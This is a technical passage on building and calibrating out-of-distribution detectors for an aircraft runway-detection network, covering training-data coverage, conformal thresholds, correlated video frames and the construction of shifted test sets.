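Suppose the runway network's training images contain no wet runways, although the ODD allows an approach in clear weather after rain. If wet tarmac changes the detector's scores a lot, the detector will reject these legitimate approaches. If it hardly changes the scores, the detector will accept the approaches and give no protection, even though the network will have to find a kind of runway missing from its training data.

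If developers collect wet-runway images only for the detector, it learns that wet runways are normal and stops raising alarms on them, even though the network handles them no better than before. Developers should therefore add a new condition to the detector's training set only after they have run the network on labelled examples of it and found the error rate acceptable. If the error rate is too high, they can retrain the network on the new images and then refit the detector, or leave the alarm in place and accept the loss of availability.

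Images collected separately, from other airports, seasons and cameras, are more useful for checking the detector than images held back from the original collection, because only they can show whether it rejects conditions it ought to accept. Calibration images should also be collected this way, since a threshold set on familiar airports will be too strict for new ones.

### Four criteria for the detector's data

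*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019) proposed four properties that a dataset should have: relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) asks developers to write data requirements under the same four headings. The criteria were written for the monitored model, but they apply equally to the detector.

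| Criterion | General meaning | Example for the runway detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant | The data matches the intended use. German road signs are not relevant to a car for UK roads. | Every "normal" image comes from inside the ODD. |
| Complete | The samples spread over the whole input domain and its parts. | Each permitted distance, sun height and runway surface appears, in combination with the others. |
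| Balanced | Features appear in suitable proportions within the dataset. | No single airport supplies most of the images. |
| Accurate | Measurement and processing reflect real operation. | The camera, compression and resizing are the same as in flight. |

Even a dataset made for the purpose needs to be checked for irrelevant images. Only 64% of the public runway images that Dario and colleagues started with lay inside their ODD. An irrelevant image harms the detector more than it harms the network. A few images of foggy approaches in the network's training set may even make the network more robust, but the same images in the detector's training set train it to accept fog.

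The accuracy of the training images and their labels also matters. If the training images were heavily compressed and the live images were not, a sensitive detector may flag every live image because of the difference in fine texture. Hodge and colleagues cite a study in which Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compared 20 detection methods. Unreliable training labels clearly reduced performance, and many of the methods could not distinguish normal images that the model had misclassified from abnormal ones.

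Completeness and balance can conflict. The detector needs enough examples of rare but legitimate conditions to learn that they are normal, so its training set should contain a higher proportion of them than the aircraft will meet in service. The calibration set, however, must contain each condition in roughly its operational proportion to predict the false-alarm rate in service, because the measured rate is an average over the images in the set.

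### Counting how much of the ODD the data covers

To measure completeness, developers divide each ODD parameter into ranges and count which combinations of ranges appear in the data. Here is a runway set reduced to four groups of images and four parameters with two ranges each:

| Image group | Distance | Sun | Runway | Surroundings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Near | High | Dry | Green |
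| 2 | Far | Low | Dry | Desert |
| 3 | Far | High | Wet | Green |
| 4 | Near | Low | Wet | Desert |

*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines t-way coverage as the number of different combinations of t values in the data, divided by the number of valid combinations. For the four groups this gives:

| Combinations counted | Possible | Present | Coverage |
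| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single values | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| Pairs | 24 | 22 | 92% |
| Triples | 32 | 16 | 50% |
| All four parameters | 16 | 4 | 25% |

Every individual value appears, so this set would pass a simple checklist. But the pair count shows that every desert image has a low sun and every green one has a high sun. No image shows a desert runway at noon, so a detector trained on this set may well reject one. Adding ten thousand images from the same four groups would leave all four percentages unchanged.

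Counting pairs is a compromise, because the number of full combinations grows exponentially with the number of parameters (*Blind-Spot Mass*, 2026). Ten parameters with five ranges each give 9.8 million full combinations, but only 15,000 triples and 1,125 pairs, and each image covers 45 of those pairs. Lanus and Freeman (2025), in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, note that the smallest set covering all combinations of a given size grows only logarithmically with the number of parameters. Full pairwise coverage is therefore realistic if the developers can choose the conditions, as in a simulator or a planned flight campaign. However, it can miss a problem that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as a low sun on a wet runway at short range.

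In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) show how far real data can fall short of full coverage. Their example is a neural network that tells a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Five parameters, divided into ranges, gave 55,296,000 combinations. They cut this to 192,000 by fixing two parameters, the other aircraft's vertical speed and the previous advice. They then removed combinations in which the aircraft were moving apart or could not collide. For example, a vertical gap of 1,500 feet is harmless with ten seconds left before the closest approach, because an aircraft limited to 3,200 feet per minute can close only about 53 feet per second. Of the 76,416 combinations left, a dataset of 1.97 million rows that was not designed for coverage contained 2,001, or 2.6%, which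 shows that the number of rows is a poor measure of coverage.

Their analysis also lists the empty combinations, which developers can turn into new simulation runs. For the runway camera, the flight-test team would use the equivalent list to decide what to photograph next. Stefani and colleagues stress that a single data point fills a cell, so a filled cell proves only that someone has sampled that region.

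One example per cell is too few for a learned detector. In *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance*, Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that a model learns from repetition, whereas a software fault appears the first time the combination that triggers it occurs. In a pilot study with several classical learning algorithms, they found that skewed frequencies sometimes hurt performance and sometimes improved it, and that adding data did not always correct the skew. Developers should therefore set a minimum count for each cell, and count flights or airports instead of frames.

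The proportions between cells need a separate check. In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), the same group compared the collision-avoidance data with the distribution they expected for each parameter. For relative altitude, the data filled 90% of the ranges, but most of it lay within 500 feet of zero, while the expected distribution spread across 2,800 feet either way. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch that is zero for a perfect match, was 1.04, and they count anything above 0.5 as a failure. The same parameter scored "good" on a second measure, Cramér's V, which, unlike the divergence, does not penalise empty ranges very heavily.

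Stefani and colleagues also tried the chi-squared test, which checks whether data fits an expected distribution. With so many rows, it rejected even a parameter that fitted almost perfectly, because a large sample makes trivial differences statistically significant. Developers with millions of frames should instead measure the size of the mismatch. Any such measure still depends on the quality of the expected distribution, which in this case came from expert judgement. They acknowledge that their broad assumption about altitude partly explains the failure.

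Coverage can also compare two datasets. Set-difference coverage is the share of combinations in one dataset that are absent from another. If it is zero for the airports an airline plans to serve, compared with the training data, then the training data contains every combination found at those airports. Lanus and Freeman describe an aircraft-spotting model that lost accuracy when researchers moved it from Southern to Northern California, but not when they moved it from north to south. The northern images contained more of the southern combinations than the southern images did of the northern ones. Retraining with a few target images chosen by set difference also gave better accuracy than retraining with the same number chosen at random.

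### Parameters that people do not think of

All these counts depend on the chosen parameters. In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid argue that this choice is the weak point. People describe an operating domain by weather, road layout and time of day, but a neural network receives arrays of numbers and may respond to something else. Their example is an object detector that labelled street art as a bus. They think refining the human description and collecting more data will at best "plug a few more holes" and may create false confidence. They would rather spend the effort on finding out what the model responds to, though they don't know how feasible that is.

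The objection is sound, but the counts still help to find gaps. An empty cell for wet runways is a gap whatever the network responds to. The objection applies only to inferring from full cells that the data is sufficient. Developers can weaken the objection in two ways.

Researchers can test which parameters matter with a method Lanus and Freeman describe. They remove one combination of conditions from the training data, retrain the model, and compare its performance on test images with and without that combination. They repeat this for each combination, keeping everything else constant. For a model that finds aircraft in satellite images, the image resolution, type of landscape and hour of day affected both the share of aircraft found and the share of detections that were correct. The season affected only the share found, and the steepest camera angle affected neither. The method takes a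 lot of computation because the model must be retrained for every combination, and it can only test parameters that someone has recorded.

Developers can also measure coverage in the network's feature space. They run the network on the training images, divide the features into clusters, and count the images in each cluster. Then they run it on new images from the ODD and look at those that fall in clusters with few or no training images. If most of these images show runways with fresh white paint, they have found a parameter missing from their list. If the detector uses the network's features, its boundary also lies in this space.

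*Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (2023) found support for combining the two ideas, since coverage predicted errors better after the researchers had learned a suitable feature space. Stefani and colleagues likewise regard coverage of parameters and coverage of features as complementary. But high coverage in feature space is no guarantee either. *M³-Test* (2026) cites an evaluation in which raising the coverage of a network's internal activity was not associated with finding more defects. Features also miss differences that the network ignores. If it ignores lens dirt, for example, clean and dirty images fall into the same cluster.

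### Learning curves as a stopping rule

A learning curve helps developers decide when to stop collecting data. They fit the detector on an eighth of the training data, then a quarter, a half and all of it, and test it each time on the same held-out images. They can then plot the false-alarm rate on normal images and the detection rate on a few known shifts, using the same threshold rule throughout. If doubling the data no longer changes either rate by more than the measurement error, more data of the same kind is unlikely to help.

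The shape of the curve depends heavily on how the developers divide the data. Suppose they have 500 images from each of 40 airports. If they add images at random, even the smallest portion contains nearly every airport, and the curve flattens early. If they add whole airports and test on other airports, the curve shows whether the detector is still learning from new places, which is closer to what the operator wants to know.

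A flat curve doesn't show how the detector will behave in conditions absent from both the training and the held-out data. If neither set includes wet runways, the curve will flatten at a low false-alarm rate, but the detector may still raise an alarm on every approach in its first rainy week of service. A flat curve also doesn't rule out a flaw in the method, since the curve for the linear autoencoder described earlier would soon flatten too. Developers should therefore use learning curves only after the coverage counts look acceptable, to judge whether each covered condition has enough examples.

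### Deriving the threshold

After fitting the detector, the developers score a fresh set of normal images and use those scores to choose the threshold. Conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that turns such scores into error guarantees, provides a rule for choosing it.

Take n calibration images and one new normal image. If all n + 1 images come independently from the same distribution, nothing distinguishes the new one, so its score is equally likely to be the highest, the second highest, and so on down to the lowest. Each place has a probability of 1/(n + 1). Now set the threshold at the m-th highest calibration score. The new image causes a false alarm only if it takes one of the top m places, so

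probability of a false alarm = m / (n + 1)

For a target rate α and n calibration images, the developers set the threshold at the m-th highest score, where m is α(n + 1) rounded down. With 999 images and a target of 1%, m is 10, so the threshold is the tenth-highest score. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) uses the same rule for a robot's OOD alarm but counts from the lowest score.

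The smallest possible m is 1, which makes the threshold the highest calibration score. With 999 images, the lowest false-alarm rate the rule can set is 0.1%. *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2026) states the same limit in terms of p-values, which can only be 1/(n + 1), 2/(n + 1) and so on. A target of 0.01% needs at least 9,999 images.

The rule controls the false-alarm rate for any detector, whatever the shape of its score distribution. Even a detector that scored images at random would have a false-alarm rate of 1%, but it would miss 99% of abnormal inputs. The calibration data therefore determines the false-alarm rate but provides no evidence about missed detections.

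### How far one calibration can be off

The 1% is an average over all the calibration sets the developers might have drawn. They draw only one, and its tenth-highest score may be unusually low or high. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) gives the distribution of the result. In terms of false alarms, the realised rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters m and n + 1 − m. This table shows what that means in practice:

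| Calibration images | Threshold | Nominal false-alarm rate | Realised rate in nine calibrations out of ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99 | Highest score | 1% | 0.05% to 3.0% |
| 999 | 10th-highest score | 1% | 0.5% to 1.6% |
| 9,999 | 100th-highest score | 1% | 0.8% to 1.2% |
| 999 | Highest score | 0.1% | 0.005% to 0.3% |

Every aircraft in the fleet uses the same threshold, so the error from an unlucky calibration does not average out in service. If the requirement sets a firm limit, the developers should choose a threshold that meets it with a stated confidence. To be 95% sure that the realised false-alarm rate is at most 1%, a team with 999 images must use the fifth-highest score instead of the tenth. The nominal rate drops to 0.5%, but the higher threshold lets through more abnormal inputs. A larger calibration set allows a lower threshold at the same confidence.

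*Beyond Validity* (2026) measures information by the expected number of calibration scores in the relevant tail. For very low rates, the total number of calibration images is misleading. Ten thousand images leave on average one score in the top 0.01%, so they provide hardly any information about scores that extreme. *Beyond Validity* also mentions methods that refit the detector many times, leaving out different images each time, so that more of the data can be used for calibration.

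Abnormal images in the calibration set can raise the threshold. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) analyses this effect. In an extreme case, ten of the 999 images show unnoticed haze and have the ten highest scores. The threshold, which is the tenth-highest score, then comes from a hazy image, so the detector will accept most images with similar haze. The false-alarm rate stays below its target, so the problem goes unnoticed unless someone looks at the highest-scoring calibration images, which takes a few minutes for a set of 999.

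The guarantee no longer holds if the mix of conditions changes. Suppose the detector rejects 20% of images of wet runways and 0.6% of images of dry ones. If 2% of the calibration images show wet runways, the overall rejection rate is about 1%. In a winter when 30% of the images show wet runways, it rises to 6.4%, even though the camera and detector are the same. Calibrating separately for each important condition would reveal the problem, but it requires at least 99 independent images per condition for a 1% limit.

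### What correlated frames do to the calibration

The derivation assumed independent images, but video frames are far from independent. At 30 frames per second, 999 consecutive frames cover 33 seconds of one approach, with one runway, one sun angle and one state of the lens, so they are closer to one independent observation than to 999.

A formula from survey statistics gives a rough correction. With b frames from each approach and a correlation ρ between frames of the same approach, n frames are worth about

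n / (1 + (b − 1)ρ)

independent ones. A thousand frames, 25 from each of 40 approaches, with a correlation of 0.5, are worth about 77. That is too few to set a rate of 1%, which needs 99. The correction is only approximate for the extreme scores that determine a threshold, but it shows why the developers should plan their calibration set by the number of approaches.

A cleaner solution is to give each approach one score, the highest among its frames, and apply the conformal rule to approaches. This suits the requirement from the previous section, which allowed an interruption in at most one approach in a hundred. The rule needs at least 99 approaches for that, or 299 if the developers want 95% confidence. If they worked with single frames, they would have to set an alarm rate of about four in a million frames, which takes at least 249,999 independent frames. Approaches to the same airport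 on the same morning are still correlated, so the 299 should cover many airports, days and aircraft.

### How many inputs a window detector must buffer

Some detectors compare a window of recent inputs with the training data, so their developers must also choose the window's length. SafeML is a family of such detectors that compares the cumulative distribution of each feature in the window with that feature's distribution in the training data. The original SafeML publications did not specify how many inputs the window should hold or how large a distance between the distributions should raise the alarm. Farhad and colleagues set out to provide rules for both.

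Their 120-frame window came from power analysis, as described earlier. For two groups of equal size, a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, the usual approximation is

samples per group ≈ 15.7 / d²

where d is the difference between the two means divided by the standard deviation. A shift of half a standard deviation takes 63 samples, or about two seconds of video. A shift of a fifth of a standard deviation takes 392, or 13 seconds. The requirement thus has to state the smallest shift that matters before anyone can choose the window.

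A follow-up paper, *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2023), replaced the formula with repeated random sampling from the data, which avoids assumptions about the distribution. This method needed 140 frames for the same simulated driving data. The two results are reasonably close, but both methods treat frames as independent. If the runway detector used one frame per second to reduce the correlation between frames, collecting 120 frames would take two minutes, but the final approach lasts only 77 seconds. Such a detector is therefore better suited to detecting drift across many flights than changes within one approach.

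To set the threshold, Farhad and colleagues started with the distance between the training data and the inputs the model had misclassified during development. They then raised this value in steps of a tenth of a standard deviation and compared how many good and bad windows exceeded it. They counted a window as good if the model was right on at least 96 of its 120 frames, and as bad only if it was wrong on all 120. They found suitable thresholds for a simulated driver with moderate habits, but the trade-off was much worse for a reckless one. Real failures will often fall between the two definitions, so the published separation between good and bad windows is probably optimistic.

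The follow-up replaces the yes-or-no alarm with an estimate of how unreliable the model is. To fit the estimate, developers need windows that cover every level of model accuracy, which they build by mixing in more and more abnormal samples, either corrupted images or examples of a class left out of training. The estimate therefore depends on the chosen corruptions, just as outlier exposure depends on the chosen outliers. Developers who only want to control false alarms can instead apply the conformal rule to windows of normal data, using at least 99 windows from separate flights for a false-alarm rate of 1%.

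### Symptoms of insufficient training data

Several results from fitting and calibration suggest that the training set is too small or too narrow:

- **The false-alarm rate is much higher at new airports than on unused images from the training airports.** The detector has learned particular places, and it needs more airports.
- **False alarms cluster in one permitted condition.** If most of them come from wet runways, that condition is rare or missing in the training data.
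- **The threshold moves a long way when the developers refit the detector on a different half of the data.** A few unusual images are determining the result.
- **The learning curve is still falling when the data runs out.** More data of the same kind would help.
- **Two conditions always appear together.** The detector cannot learn that each is normal on its own, as with desert runways and a low sun.
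- **Detection is good for the kinds of abnormal input used in training and poor for a kind left out.** The detector has learned those examples and little that carries over to others.
- **Features from new, permitted images fall into clusters that the training images leave almost empty.** The ODD contains a variation that nobody put on the parameter list.

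## Building a test set of shifted inputs

None of these checks measures how many abnormal inputs the detector misses. Measuring that requires abnormal inputs, which testers have to choose because nobody can sample them at random. The testers list the kinds of shift, grade each one by severity, find images of it, record whether the monitored model fails on each image, and keep some kinds of shift from the developers until the end.

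### Listing and grading the shifts

Most of the list comes from documents the project already has. The hazard analysis describes the situations in which a wrong runway position could cause an accident. The camera's failure modes include frost, lost focus and a frozen image. Every limit in the ODD suggests a shift just beyond it. Incident records, from this aircraft or similar ones, add events that nobody predicted. For the runway camera, the list might begin like this:

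| Origin | Shift | Mild, moderate and severe grades | Main source of images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ODD limit | Fog | Visibility of 5 km, 2 km and 800 m | Recorded flights |
| ODD limit | Dusk | Sun 3° above, on and 3° below the horizon | Recorded flights |
| Camera failure modes | Lost focus | Blur of 1, 3 and 8 pixels | Staged, then image filters |
| Camera failure modes | Frost or dirt on the window | 2%, 10% and 30% of the view covered | Staged |
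| Camera failure modes | Black, white or frozen image | None | Generated |
| Hazard analysis | Vehicles on the runway | 1%, 5% and 20% of the runway hidden | Simulated, some staged |
| Hazard analysis | Road or canal that resembles a runway | Slight, fair and close resemblance | Recorded flights |
| Incident records | Markings changed during building work | One, several and all markings changed | Simulated, some recorded |

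*Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) sorts shifts into five categories: new classes of object, deliberate attacks, distributional shifts such as a change in contrast, noise from minor sensor faults, and faults so severe that the image loses its meaning. These categories help testers find gaps in a list of shifts. The table above, for example, has no deliberate attacks. If the security analysis covers them, the testers should write that down, or a reviewer will take their absence for an omission.

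Shifts also combine, and coverage counts like those in the previous section can suggest combinations to add. Some will be absurd. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, give the example of sunshine with snow and a rainbow, and they filter suggestions by how likely the conditions are and how hard the images would be to get. They then run the model on the new images and expect its measured performance to fall at first, as it did in their trials with a stop-sign recogniser and a network that finds railway tracks. A fall means that the images have exposed weaknesses. Selecting images this way is sensible because a detector can't catch errors that the model doesn't make. If the model fails on 2% of mildly foggy images, a thousand of them contain only 20 errors. But a set selected for failures has a higher failure rate than the aircraft will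 meet in service, so testers can't use it to estimate the rate in service.

Grades of severity should use measurable quantities, such as visibility in kilometres. The grades built into image-processing software aren't comparable from one shift to another. For example, at the highest of three grades, Dario and colleagues' runway network made errors on 29% of foggy images and 82% of noisy ones.

### Finding the images

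Recorded images are the best evidence, and archives often contain more shifts than anyone has labelled. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) built three medical test collections from 14 datasets, partly by sorting recordings by condition. It divided frames from surgical videos by the amount of smoke (none, medium or heavy) and treated the smoke-free frames as normal. For brain scans, it held out every scan from one scanner model as the shift. An airline could sort its approach videos by weather report and camera serial number in the same way. However, archives contain few examples of the most dangerous conditions, because crews avoid them.

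Engineers can fill some of the gaps by staging faults. They can smear dirt on the camera window or put the lens out of focus, then have the pilots fly an ordinary approach using other instruments.

Simulation can produce scenes that nobody would stage, such as a lorry on a busy runway. *Identifying Out-of-Distribution Samples in Real-Time for Safety-Critical 2D Object Detection* (2022) reports training a network for an aviation task with renderings of five 3D models and testing it on 332 rendered objects made from three others. But all the unfamiliar objects were renderings, while the familiar ones came from an existing image collection, so a detector could have scored well just by recognising computer graphics. Testers can rule this out by rendering some familiar objects too and checking that the detector accepts them.

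Image filters are the easiest source, since one normal image yields a version for every shift and grade, usually with the same correct answer. They are also the least realistic. Real fog hides the far end of the runway first, but a filter that spreads fog evenly over an image hides near and far objects equally. Processing can also leave traces that the detector reacts to. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) excluded two established test sets because obvious image artefacts made detection trivial. To check for traces, testers can run normal images through the same software with the filter's strength at zero. If the alarm rate rises, the detector is reacting to the processing. They should also compare the detector's results on filtered and real images for at least a few shifts. If it rejects 95% of images with artificial fog but 60% of those with real fog of the same density,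 the results for every other filter are doubtful.

The last source is classes of images held out of training and used as the shifted inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) does this with classes such as scans that show disease. For the runway network, the held-out class could be all concrete runways. These images are real and their labels are reliable, but a network trained without them differs from the one used in flight. The result is therefore evidence about the detector's design, and the final detector still needs its own tests.

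### Recording whether the model fails

Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag a change in appearance. Zhang and colleagues treat a blurred photograph of a dog as normal because a good classifier should still recognise the dog. Gutbrod and colleagues want detectors to separate such images from normal ones because medical training data is often too limited for the model to handle them. Recording whether the model's answer to each image was acceptable settles the question case by case, because an alarm on a blurred image is justified if the model fails on it.

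Ferreira and colleagues record two results for every image: whether the detector recognised the shift and whether its decision helped the system. They make an exception for new classes of object, for which they always count an alarm as correct. The hazard analysis may require the same exception for a lorry on the runway, even if the network draws an accurate box around the runway. Testers should also record whether each image lies inside the ODD, because the detector may be required to raise an alarm outside it even when the model still performs well.

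Eilers, Burton and colleagues argue in *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions* (2023) that a detector must recognise inputs linked to increased risk early enough for the system to reach a safe state. Separate images can't show whether a detector reacts in time, so the test set also needs some recordings of complete approaches in which fog thickens or frost spreads, with the frame where the model first fails marked.

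### Why inputs close to normal matter most

Researchers call shifted inputs "near" if they resemble normal data and "far" if they are obviously different. According to Eilers and colleagues, near inputs are more likely to reflect a lack of training data, while far inputs are more likely to reflect a change in content. Near inputs matter most because other safeguards are less likely to catch them. A brightness check can catch a black image, and a pilot will notice it, but a taxiway in evening light passes the check and looks ordinary to the pilot. Even so, many benchmarks rely on far inputs, as *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues, 2024) points out.

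A detector can score well on far inputs and still do worse than guessing on near ones. Most published scores are AUROC values, the probability that a detector gives a random abnormal image a more abnormal score than a random normal one. As a percentage, guessing scores 50. *RankOOD* (2025) reports that, with everyday photographs as the normal images, one version of the Mahalanobis method scored 98 on handwritten digits but 44 and 49 on two other sets of everyday photographs. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) describes a better detector, which scored 100 on far images and averaged 90 on near ones.

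The average over near inputs can still hide particular failures. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) tested detectors on 64 classes of unfamiliar object, with thresholds that accepted 95% of normal images. The best detector missed 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which the network often took for sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which it took for bagels. The paper recommends publishing the result for every class so that readers can look up the ones that matter to them.

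Far inputs still belong in the test set because some detectors fail on them. Bitterwolf and colleagues also made 17 sets of simple artificial images, including plain black, white and grey ones. With one network, the Mahalanobis method accepted every black, white and grey image, while a check of the network's confidence rejected them all. Three methods that did well on photographs each failed several of these tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. These tests take only a few minutes and are worth running because a dead camera can produce a black image.

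In systems that draw boxes around objects, many detectors score only the boxes, so they cannot flag an object the network missed. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa et al., 2025) found that the network drew no box in 59% of the images in one standard test set, so the published scores rested on the remaining images. Results were much worse when every actual object was counted. Detectors correctly identified about 14% of near objects (those that resemble familiar ones) and only about 3% or 9% of the most distant ones, depending on the type of detector. The networks ignored most of the rest, although they more often mistook near objects for familiar ones. A test with vehicles on the runway should therefore count every vehicle, whether or not the network draws a box around it.

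### The runway detectors on corrupted images

Dario and colleagues ran a test of this kind with image filters. They divided the 7,868 training images inside the ODD by runway, because images of one runway are too similar to be split between training and validation. This gave 6,410 images of 22 runways for training and 1,458 images of five others for validation. The normal test set had 2,212 images of 79 further runways. All the images were synthetic, generated with Google Earth Studio. The public test set also contains real footage, but they left it out because the network was trained only on synthetic images.

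On the normal test set, the three detectors together caught about half of the errors, but they also rejected correctly handled images that made up 31% of the test set. Images outside the ODD, which were still in the test set, account for 16 of those 31 percentage points, and an ODD limit requires rejecting them. On the images inside the ODD, the OOD and model-error detectors caught a third of the errors and needlessly rejected 19% of the images.

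The second test applied five filters at three grades to all 2,212 images, giving 33,180 corrupted images. The filters did not change the aircraft's recorded position and attitude, so the ODD check could not detect the corruption. The table shows the OOD detector's results. The last column adds the safety gain and the availability cost.

| Corruption | Grade | Network's error rate | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Share of images rejected |
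| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brightness | Light | 0.281 | 0.043 | 0.572 | 81% |
| | Moderate | 0.451 | 0.005 | 0.537 | 98% |
| | Severe | 0.605 | 0.000 | 0.395 | 100% |
| Defocus blur | Light | 0.246 | 0.173 | 0.267 | 34% |
| | Moderate | 0.421 | 0.000 | 0.579 | 100% |
| | Severe | 0.616 | 0.000 | 0.384 | 100% |
| Fog | Light | 0.242 | 0.153 | 0.311 | 40% |
| | Moderate | 0.261 | 0.062 | 0.587 | 79% |
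| | Severe | 0.293 | 0.012 | 0.666 | 95% |
| Frosted blur | Light | 0.272 | 0.220 | 0.144 | 20% |
| | Moderate | 0.386 | 0.327 | 0.134 | 19% |
| | Severe | 0.407 | 0.124 | 0.433 | 72% |
| Gaussian noise | Light | 0.319 | 0.000 | 0.679 | 100% |
| | Moderate | 0.600 | 0.000 | 0.400 | 100% |
| | Severe | 0.816 | 0.000 | 0.184 | 100% |

Residual hazard was 0.005 under a moderate brightness change and 0.327 under moderate frosted blur. The difference comes from how many images the detector rejected, shown in the last column. It rejects 19% of normal test images, and it rejected almost exactly the same share under light or moderate frosted blur. The share rose only when the blur was severe, although the network's error rate nearly doubles at the moderate grade. Frosted blur scrambles neighbouring pixels, which probably changes the detector's four image statistics very little. The detector rejected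 every image under moderate defocus blur, even though the two blurs sound similar.

The headline result therefore depends on which rows the tester includes. These are the shares of the network's errors that the OOD detector caught in different selections from the table:

| Images in the test set | Errors caught |
| --- | --- |
| All 15 corruptions | 82% |
| Severe grades only | 95% |
| Light grades only | 57% |
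| Everything except frosted blur | 91% |
| Frosted blur only | 37% |

A supplier could truthfully report any of the five figures, so the test report should give every row, and the reviewer should look at the worst ones first. Dario and colleagues call for principled methods of collecting and selecting data for such tests.

### Detector rankings change with the test set

The ranking of detectors, like their scores, can change from one dataset to another. Zhang and colleagues compared about 40 methods and found no overall winner. On a set of small photographs, the KNN method, which measures the distance to the most similar training images, scored 91 on near inputs, while ASH, which simplifies the network's features before scoring them, scored 75. On the much larger ImageNet collection, ASH scored 78 and KNN scored 71.

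The ranking of methods can also reverse between near and far inputs. The table shows AUROC scores that Montoya and colleagues measured for four methods using the same object detector design. The first two columns of scores are for a network trained on everyday photographs, and the last is for one trained on street scenes.

| Method | Near objects | Far objects | Objects far from street scenes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
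| Energy (combines the network's raw class scores) | 86.5 | 82.3 | 72.4 |
| ReAct (caps unusually large features first) | 85.1 | 75.2 | 65.7 |
| Confidence (highest class probability) | 73.8 | 77.3 | 80.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 59.8 | 64.9 | 89.5 |

Mahalanobis distance goes from last place to first. Some of that change may come from the training data, since the last column uses another network trained on different data. But ReAct and confidence swap places between the first two columns, which use the same network.

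A detector can also do well in one kind of weather and badly in a similar one. Ferreira and colleagues tested three detectors on 79 test sets and scored them from −1 (always wrong) to 1 (always right), with 0 for guessing. One detector, based on reconstruction error, scored 0.81 on traffic signs in heavy snow and −0.28 on the same signs in heavy fog. On everyday photographs, it did better in fog (0.47) than in snow (−0.01). The differences between the three detectors over all the test sets were not statistically significant. The study used a small, old network, so the scores themselves are weak evidence about current systems.

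Gutbrod and colleagues compared 24 methods on their medical collections and concluded that the top methods on natural-image benchmarks will probably perform poorly on medical images. Henriksson (2020), in *On Improving Validity of Deep Neural Networks in Safety Critical Applications*, found that small variations in the monitored network could drastically change a detector's performance. A team can therefore use published rankings to draw up a shortlist, but it needs to test the shortlisted methods on its own shifts and its own network before choosing one.

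### Familiar objects in "unfamiliar" test sets

Some published scores are wrong because the supposedly unfamiliar images contain familiar objects. Bitterwolf and colleagues examined 400 random images from each of the test sets commonly used with ImageNet, which has 1,000 object classes. They left out unclear cases and counted the images that showed an object from one of those classes.

| Test set | Images with a familiar object |
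| --- | --- |
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of these errors come from the class names. Places has a class "hayfield", while ImageNet has a class "hay". Others are accidental, such as an aeroplane in a picture of the sky. Both kinds lower the scores of good detectors. In one image of a flying fox, a strong network confidently recognised some oranges in the background, which counted as a missed detection. A weaker network mistook the animal for a squirrel monkey, but with low confidence, which counted as a correct rejection. In the Species set, more than 85% of the images that one strong detector appeared to miss contained familiar objects.

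Contamination also distorts comparisons between near and far inputs. Zhang and colleagues use a version of SSB-hard as one of their two near sets for ImageNet. If 41.6% of its images are familiar, a detector that separated familiar from unfamiliar objects perfectly would score only about 79, because it couldn't tell those images from normal ones. Bad labelling may therefore explain some of the apparent difficulty of near inputs on ImageNet. The result for fur seals doesn't have this weakness, because it comes from NINCO, a set of 5,879 images that Bitterwolf and colleagues checked one by one.

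Later work has found the same problem in other test sets and begun to fix it. Montoya and colleagues found 106 images with people or parts of people and 142 with dining tables in the standard test sets for object detection, although both were familiar classes. They removed these images and released a checked collection of 7,767. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists NINCO and ImageNet-OOD among its test sets. ImageNet-OOD contains 31,807 manually selected images from 637 classes.

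A runway test set can go wrong in the same way. If testers label images "fog" from the airport's weather report, some will show a clear approach with fog only beyond the runway. A set of desert airports may include irrigated ones that look just like the training data. Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that building a clean and difficult test set requires checking the images by hand. For a large set, checking a few hundred random images of each shift will at least show whether many of the labels are wrong.

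### Keeping whole shift types out of development

Developers need some shifted images to compare detectors and adjust their settings. Zhang and colleagues note that several earlier studies used the test images for this, which makes the results too optimistic. Their benchmark provides separate tuning images from classes that do not appear in the test set. In the benchmark's first version, the training outliers shared classes with the test set, so detectors could learn the "unknown" classes in advance. The current version corrects this mistake.

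A test set can leak when developers use it to choose between versions of a detector, even if nobody trains on it. Suppose they try 20 versions on the same 200 images of one shift, and every version has a true detection rate of 80% on such images. If the versions' mistakes are unrelated, the best one will appear to catch about 85% by chance alone. Real versions share many of their mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller.

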